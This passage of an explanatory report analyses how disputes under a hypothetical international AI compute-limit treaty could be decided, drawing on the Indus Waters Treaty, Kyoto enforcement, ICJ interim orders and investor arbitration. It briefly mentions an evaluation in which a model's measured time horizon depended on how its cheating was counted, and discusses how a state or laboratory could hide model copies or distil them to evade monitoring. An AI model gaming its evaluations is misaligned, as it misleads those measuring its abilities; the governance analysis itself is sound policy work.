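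Latif (2026) reports in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* that the court prohibited India from pouring concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after Lino's final decision. India must also give notice of any change to the construction schedule, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*. The court refused several other measures Pakistan had wanted, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended* (2026).

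India's foreign ministry replied that the rulings would "have no effect" on its projects. India regards the court as illegally constituted and appointed no members to it, so the court has five members instead of seven. India admitted Lino, the expert it had requested, to its dams but did not admit the court, which had to visit a Pakistani plant instead. In November 2025, according to Pakistan's foreign ministry, India also stayed away from a meeting with Lino. The PCA still lists his case as pending.

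The sorting rules gave India a respectable legal reason to ignore one of the two bodies well before the suspension. They did not cause the suspension itself, which followed an attack and decades of hostility. But they also left the court short of evidence, since it was interpreting design rules for dams it had never seen. State B could similarly admit an engineer to its data centre, boycott the arbitration, and then complain that the arbitrators did not understand the facts.

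### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 avoided this problem by having technical reviewers and then lawyers work on the same case. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries between 2008 and 2012. Governments could not measure national emissions directly, so they calculated them from fuel use and other data, much as a laboratory might calculate the size of a training run.

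Specialists from other countries reviewed these accounts every year. If they found a problem that the government did not fix, their report could send it to an enforcement branch of ten people. The parties to the protocol elected the members, who needed legal experience and served as individuals. The normal procedure had these steps:

1. The branch decided within three weeks whether to take up the case.
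2. The government had ten weeks to reply in writing and could ask for a hearing.
3. The branch gave a preliminary finding, normally within four weeks of the reply or the hearing.
4. The government had another ten weeks to respond.
5. The branch made its final decision within four weeks.

The whole procedure took about 35 weeks, and a faster version for disputes about a country's right to trade emissions took about 16. A decision needed the support of three-quarters of the members, including a majority of those from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group alone could rule against a government. A council of states deciding AI disputes could use a similar double majority to stop one power's allies from outvoting everyone else.

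The branch took up eight cases between 2008 and 2012. It dropped the one against Canada, which had set up its register of emissions permits late but before the hearing. It found Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia in breach, mostly because of weak systems for calculating emissions. Most of them lost the right to trade emissions until they fixed the problem. All seven eventually did, Greece in about seven months.

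Croatia's case was the most like an argument over which operations count. Its limit was 95% of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five for the five years. In 1990 Croatia had been part of Yugoslavia and had received electricity from power stations in other republics, so it added 3.5 million tonnes to its figure for that year. This increased its total allowance by

$$5 \times 0.95 \times 3.5 \approx 16.6 \text{ million tonnes}.$$

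Governments had approved the addition in 2006 under the protocol's parent treaty. The reviewers asked whether it was valid under the protocol, and in 2009 the branch decided that it was not. Croatia appealed to the full membership, then withdrew the appeal in 2011 and accepted the lower figure. The technical reviewers spotted a legal problem in a calculation and the lawyers ruled on it, without anyone first having to decide whether the problem was technical or legal.

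This record comes from countries that had something to gain from the system. Several of the seven had permits to sell, and defying the protocol would have been awkward for an EU member. Canada had less to lose by leaving. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17% above the 1990 level. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, had estimated that meeting the target would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave a year's notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left sixteen days before the five-year period ended. The branch could rule on a country's total emissions only after the period was over, so it never ruled on Canada's.

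If Canada had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and missed its target, the main penalty would have been losing 1.3 tonnes of its next emissions allowance for every tonne over the limit. Governments negotiated those later allowances and could refuse to accept one. An AI agreement could stop a state from escaping penalties through withdrawal by keeping it liable for any training run that began before it gave notice.

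The protocol offers no evidence about how the United States or China would treat such a branch, because the United States never ratified it and China had no emissions limit under it.

### Sorting questions about AI

Suppose A and B had copied the Indus system, so that a neutral engineer decided a listed set of questions and arbitrators decided everything else. Only some of their disputes would be easy to assign to one or the other.

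| Question | Who would decide | Could A and B disagree about that? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips run at 30% or 40% of full speed? | The engineer | Probably not |
| Does post-training count towards the main limit? | The arbitrators | Probably not |
| How many 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation? | Unclear | Yes. Engineers can compare the workloads, but the agreement has to say what makes them equal |
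| Was the evaluation adequate? | Unclear | Yes. It depends on testing practice and on how much certainty the agreement demands |
| Did B's government know about the run? | The arbitrators | Perhaps, if the evidence is in the logs |
| Must B delete the model? | The arbitrators | Probably not |

Whether an evaluation is adequate is the AI equivalent of whether a dam has a "sound and economical design". Evaluators have had much less time than dam builders to agree on a standard, so an engineer deciding whether B's tests were adequate would be choosing a standard as much as applying one. For example, METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated cheating. B could argue that how to treat cheating is a question of statistical method for an expert, A could argue that it requires a legal interpretation of the word "ability" in the agreement, and both would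 be partly right.

A and B would also have the same motives as India and Pakistan. A would be worried about every laboratory in B, so it would want a ruling from the arbitrators that covered future models. B would prefer an engineer whose decision applied to one model and no longer mattered once the laboratory replaced it. If the evidence about that model looked bad, B might then argue that the question was legal. Arguing about the forum would help B, because its laboratory could keep using the model in the meantime.

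Drafters could reduce the problem by listing the engineer's questions individually, as the Indus treaty does, and avoiding the word "technical". They should also give one person the power to allocate each case within a few days. Under the Indus treaty, the expert and the court each rule on their own competence, so both ended up with the same two dams. A list of AI questions would need frequent revision. The Indus list of canals, drains and dams has remained usable since 1960, but an AI list written before models could use tools would have missed A's complaint about the harness.

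A better solution is to make the allocation matter less. An engineer could start work on the day of the complaint, whoever was going to make the final decision, and report a figure for each plausible reading of the agreement. In the earlier example, the engineer would report that B's laboratory used $0.96 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if post-training does not count and $1.02 \times 10^{24}$ if it does. The arbitrators would then choose the reading without measuring anything. This follows Kyoto's order of work, and it would secure the logs early in the dispute. It works less well for evaluations, because there may be dozens of defensible harnesses, too many for the engineer to test. Either the arbitrators or the agreement would have to narrow the choice first.

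## How long a ruling takes and what it can order

An engineer could secure the logs on the day of a complaint, but someone would still have to act on the findings before training ended. Suppose B's laboratory starts a 30-day training run on 1,000 chips and A complains on day 10. A decision to stop the run would have to come within 20 days. The table gives each procedure's deadlines, or the length of a real case, as days of the run.

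| Procedure | Deadline or example | When a decision would come | Before the run ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 5 days for B's answer, then 24 hours to admit inspectors | Inspection on day 16 at best, no deadline for the ruling | Only if both powers agree quickly |
| ICJ, interim order | 10 days in a 2017 death penalty case, 28 days in a case about Gaza | Day 20 or day 38 | Sometimes |
| Iran deal | 65 days unless extended | Day 75 | No |
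| WTO panel, urgent case | 20 days of consultations, then 3 months | After day 120 | No |
| Neutral expert | Baglihar, about 2 years | About day 740 | No |
| ICAO Council | Flight MH17, 38 months | About day 1,170 | No |
| ICJ, final judgment | *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 46 months | About day 1,410 | No |

The Iran deal's separate rule on access to suspicious sites comes close, but with its 24-day process, inspectors would reach the data centre on day 34. The long cases are a slightly unfair comparison, because nobody needed an answer within weeks. The ICAO Council, for example, ruled on an attack that happened almost eight years before the complaint.

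AI also changes quickly while a case is under way. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, the lead on its index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands about 28 times during a case as long as the whaling dispute. A late ruling could still be useful, since a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. But if an agreement's duties applied only to the most advanced models, the ruling might concern a model they no longer covered.

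### The tests for an interim order

Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five tests for the ICJ's interim orders, which the court calls provisional measures. A would have to show that:

1. on a first look, the court has jurisdiction;
2. the rights A claims are plausible;
3. the order would protect those rights;
4. without it, they could suffer harm that a final judgment could not repair;
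5. the risk is real and imminent.

A request that fails any one of these tests fails altogether, as the cases collected by Verfassungsblog (2025) illustrate.

The law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg applies similar tests, with two differences that would suit AI. First, it can act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, as well as to protect the rights of the states in the case. An AI tribunal with a similar power could act against a danger to the public. Second, the Hamburg tribunal can act while the two sides are still appointing arbitrators, if they have not agreed within two weeks on another court to hear the request. For A, those two weeks would last until day 24.

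A could easily meet the jurisdiction test if the agreement provided for compulsory jurisdiction, but the court's initial view of its jurisdiction may be wrong. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. It later found that it lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims, according to *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*.

Plausibility is harder to predict. Saengkrai and Yüksel explain that in some cases the ICJ has asked only whether the claimed right has a possible basis in law, but in most recent cases it has also wanted some evidence that the other state was violating the right. The agreement would state A's right to have B stay under $10^{24}$ FLOP. As evidence of a violation, A might have a rough estimate of compute from the data centre's power use, which could be enough at this stage. If the dispute were about a capability threshold, A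 would struggle to provide evidence, because on day 10 the finished model wouldn't exist yet and nobody could test it.

The argument over irreparable harm would probably decide the request. B would say that finishing the run hurts nobody, since the laboratory can delete the model if B loses. A would reply that someone could copy or steal it first. A would have a much better case against a release, because once the laboratory has published the model's parameters, no court can get them back. A court that refused to stop the training might therefore still order B to keep the model in one building and release nothing. That order would restrict B less and give A much of the same protection, unless the danger lay in what the model itself might do during training or testing.

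The ICJ has previously let a state continue a disputed project at its own risk. In 1991 Finland asked it to stop Denmark from building a bridge that tall Finnish drilling rigs could not pass under. The court refused because it expected to give judgment before any rig would need to pass, but it warned that it might later order Denmark to change or dismantle the bridge. The two countries settled, and Denmark paid Finland. B's laboratory could finish its model on similar terms, but unlike Denmark, it could hide a copy of what it built.

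B could also defeat the urgency test by making a promise. In 2009 Belgium asked the court to keep Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, in Senegal until the case was over. Senegal promised not to let him leave, and the court refused the request. It also refused Nicaragua's request for an order against German support for Israel. ASIL's *ICJ's Provisional Measures Approach in Nicaragua v. Germany* reports that, in Judge Iwasawa's reading, Germany's own statements showed there was no urgency. If B promised to hold back its model and inspectors could check that it did, A would get most of what it wanted within days, without a ruling.

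### How quickly interim orders come

In Opinio Juris' *I Did the Math! (Provisional Measures and the ICJ)* (2022), a lawyer counted the days between request and hearing for 15 requests. The shortest wait was 7 days and the longest about 54, so A could expect a hearing between day 17 and day 64, and the order would come later. The count is informal, but Gapsa's statistical study, *How Urgent is Urgent?*, similarly concludes that these proceedings lack predictability. That is a serious defect if a government has to choose between waiting for the court and attacking a data centre.

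South Africa waited 28 days for the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to issue an order on Gaza, which the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians* calls a quick turnaround for the court. The court held a hearing 7 days after India's request in the case of Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom Pakistan had sentenced to death. The day after the request, the court's president wrote to Pakistan, asking it to do nothing that would make a later order pointless. Such a letter is not binding, but the president of an AI tribunal could send one on day 11.

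Arbitrators are often slower. BIICL's *Provisional Measures in Investor-State Arbitration* (2023) found that tribunals hearing investors' claims against governments took an average of 81 days to decide requests about the investor's safety and 185 days to decide requests to preserve evidence. In an AI dispute, the order to preserve training logs would have to come first.

Commercial arbitration offers a faster procedure. Under the rules of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator must decide within five days of receiving a case, and investors have used this procedure against Moldova. The parties to an AI agreement could keep a few such arbitrators on call, with an engineer to advise them, and A could then have an order by about day 16.

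### Whether states obey

In 2001 the ICJ ruled that its interim orders are binding, a question lawyers had argued about for decades. The case concerned Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities in Arizona had not told of his right to consular help. On 3 March 1999 the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay his execution, but Arizona executed him the same day. The court ruled that the United States had broken this order.

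Saengkrai and Yüksel studied requests up to the end of 2024. After the LaGrand ruling, states asked for more measures per request, while the court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. The change was clearest in cases without an imminent threat to life or active fighting, where the court granted fewer requests. They don't claim that the ruling caused all this. A dispute over a training run would normally involve no such threat or fighting, so A should not assume that the judges would help.

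Since 2001, states have disobeyed the substance of interim orders in about half of cases, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives a similar figure and adds that compliance is declining. Several of the best-known failures concerned wars, where complying would have meant giving up a military campaign. A government would give up less by pausing a training run, unless it regards the model as a weapon.

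States have always sent in reports when the court ordered them to, but the reports are poor evidence of compliance. Myanmar filed twelve, totalling almost 1,600 pages, in The Gambia's genocide case against it, and Völkerrechtsblog still counts it among the states that did not comply. Since February 2026 the court's rules have required it to publish at least part of each report it asks for, although it can decide otherwise if a party objects. An AI tribunal could order B to preserve its logs and report the computation used each day, and the tribunal could publish the total without revealing the model's design. A's engineers could check a daily figure against the data centre's power use, which no one could do with a general statement that B is complying.

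A state that disobeys an interim order faces little penalty. The ICJ found that Nicaragua had violated an order about disputed territory on its border with Costa Rica. The violation forced Costa Rica to return to court for a second order, but the court refused to make Nicaragua pay for the extra proceedings. In 2024 the court found that Russia had broken an interim order by keeping its ban on the Mejlis, which represents the Crimean Tatars, even though Ukraine had failed to prove that the ban was racial discrimination. On that reasoning, B would break the law by ignoring an order to pause its run, even if the run later turned out to be under the limit.

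This rule is sensible because without it, any government confident of winning could ignore the court. But when the ICJ has later found that it lacked jurisdiction, it has not ruled on whether the state disobeyed the interim order. Völkerrechtsblog's *When does the obligation to comply with provisional measures end* argues that the order to suspend Russia's military operation probably lapsed with the judgment on jurisdiction. A government that expects to win on jurisdiction can therefore risk disobeying an interim order.

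### Remedies once the model exists

Most rulings, like the one on whaling, order a state to stop or change what it is doing. After day 30, stopping the training run achieves nothing, because B's laboratory has the model. The model has 20 billion parameters and takes up 40 gigabytes when each is stored at 16 bits, so it would fit on a phone.

A tribunal could order the laboratory to delete the model. Domestic law has some precedent for this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' photos without proper consent. Inspectors could watch B's laboratory erase every copy they knew about but could not prove that there were no others. A deletion order should also cover any text the model had written for training other models, because the laboratory could use that text to pass on much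 of the model's ability to a smaller, legal successor. If the laboratory had already published the parameters, people in dozens of countries would have copies, and deletion in B would accomplish almost nothing.

Continued monitoring is meant to control the chips that the model runs on, since the model itself may survive. The draft by Scher and colleagues raises the possibility of chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. It also requires owners of AI chips to power them down when the available verification methods are inadequate. These measures are strong against another large training run but less useful against an existing model, because the draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single one could hold B's model, and 16 could hold a model with about 640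 billion parameters. This monitoring would therefore contain only very large models.

Taking away a state's vote does not affect the model. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW and apparently behaved no differently. The threat of losing its vote might have more influence on a government that wanted a say in next year's thresholds.

Compensation requires proof of damage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the ICJ for more than \$11 billion from Uganda over its conduct in a war, and in 2022 the court awarded \$325 million. If nobody has misused a model, A has no damage from it to claim for. If criminals later used it to attack A's hospitals, A would have to trace the attack to that model. An agreement could avoid the problem by setting a fixed charge for every $10^{22}$ FLOP above the limit. The charge would have to outweigh what a state hopes to gain by cheating, which is difficult when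 it hopes to gain a military advantage.

All these remedies work better before the laboratory has finished or copied the model. Drafters would therefore gain more from a fast interim procedure than from severe final penalties.

### A run stopped by mistake

A fast procedure will sometimes stop the wrong laboratory. Suppose an arbitrator pauses B's run on day 12, and 20 days later an engineer reports that it would have stayed well under the limit. The laboratory has not lost its work, since developers routinely save partly trained models and can resume from the last saved version. It has lost the use of its chips. If a chip rents for \$2 an hour, the cost is

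$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times 20 \times \$2 = \$960{,}000.$$

With 100,000 chips, the same pause would cost \$96 million, or possibly less if the laboratory could use the chips for permitted work in the meantime. The lost time could cost much more. The typical leader holds its position for seven weeks, so a three-week delay might decide which company leads next, but nobody could prove how much money that was worth.

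Saengkrai and Yüksel note that it remains uncertain whether a state in B's position can claim anything when its opponent obtains an interim order and then loses the case. The ICJ has never penalised a state for an unsuccessful request. This encourages governments to ask for orders, and in an AI dispute a state might ask for one just to slow a rival down.

Courts in England and many other countries usually require a party that wants an interim order to promise to compensate the other side for any harm the order causes if the party later loses the case. An AI tribunal could demand the same promise from a state that asks for chips to be idled, limited to the cost of leaving them idle. Small states might then be afraid to complain about large laboratories, so a fund paid for by all members could cover the compensation when a complaint was reasonable but mistaken.

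The European Union has had to pay a company a small amount of compensation for wrongly blocking a takeover. In 2001 the European Commission blocked Schneider Electric's takeover of another French manufacturer, and the EU's courts annulled the decision the next year. Schneider asked for about €1.7 billion, but in 2009 the Court of Justice allowed it to recover only part of the costs of going through the Commission's second review.

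### Claims by companies

Only states can bring cases at the ICJ, so B's laboratory could not bring its own, and B's government might be the one that halted the run. A foreign owner could instead turn to an investment treaty. In more than 2,000 of these treaties, governments have promised to treat one another's investors fairly and not to seize their property without compensation, and many let an investor take the government to arbitration. If a company from a third country, C, owned the laboratory, it could bring a claim against B for obeying the order to stop.

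The usual objection is that such claims deter governments from regulating. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain cigarette packaging before introducing its own. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion over its decision to close nuclear plants. More than half went to Vattenfall, a Swedish company that had taken Germany to arbitration. Germany's constitutional court had also required compensation, so the arbitration was only part of the pressure to pay.

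Tribunals don't always side with investors. Philip Morris lost its case against Australia because it had moved its Australian business to a Hong Kong company in order to sue. It also lost against Uruguay, whose tobacco rules the tribunal accepted as genuine health measures, and had to pay \$7 million towards Uruguay's costs. But the Uruguay case took six years, and an AI regulator with 20 days to act might well hesitate if it expected a similar dispute with a much richer company.

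Governments are negotiating a replacement for these tribunals at the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). The preamble to UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a standing mechanism* (2025) lists complaints about the present system, including high costs, long proceedings and inconsistent decisions. In September 2025 the negotiators decided to write separate statutes for a permanent tribunal and an appellate one.

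UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III on the work of its fifty-fourth session* (2026) records where negotiations on a permanent investment tribunal stood in March 2026. Most delegations that spoke wanted the tribunal to hear investors' claims under investment treaties, and some also wanted it to hear claims under contracts and domestic laws. Delegations generally agreed that governments would have to consent expressly before the tribunal could replace other forums. They had not settled how many ratifications the tribunal would need to start. Suggestions ranged from 10 to 75 or more, and some governments taking part in the negotiations may never join.

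The new tribunal would do little for most AI laboratories. An agreement to limit AI is not an investment treaty, so a laboratory would still need a foreign owner and a suitable treaty between the owner's country and its own. National courts would enforce only awards of money, so the laboratory could not count on them to restart its training run. It could not expect quick help from arbitrators under the present system either, because they take an average of 100 days to decide an investor's request for interim measures, according to BIICL.

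An AI agreement could let governments block investors' claims against orders made under it, as the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries, does for claims against tobacco controls. In return, it could give any laboratory, foreign or domestic, a right to recover the direct costs of a mistaken pause. A laboratory that lost its lead would recover far less than it had lost. But if regulators risked having to pay for a leading laboratory's lost profits, they would probably wait to order a pause until they were certain, and by then the laboratory would have finished training.
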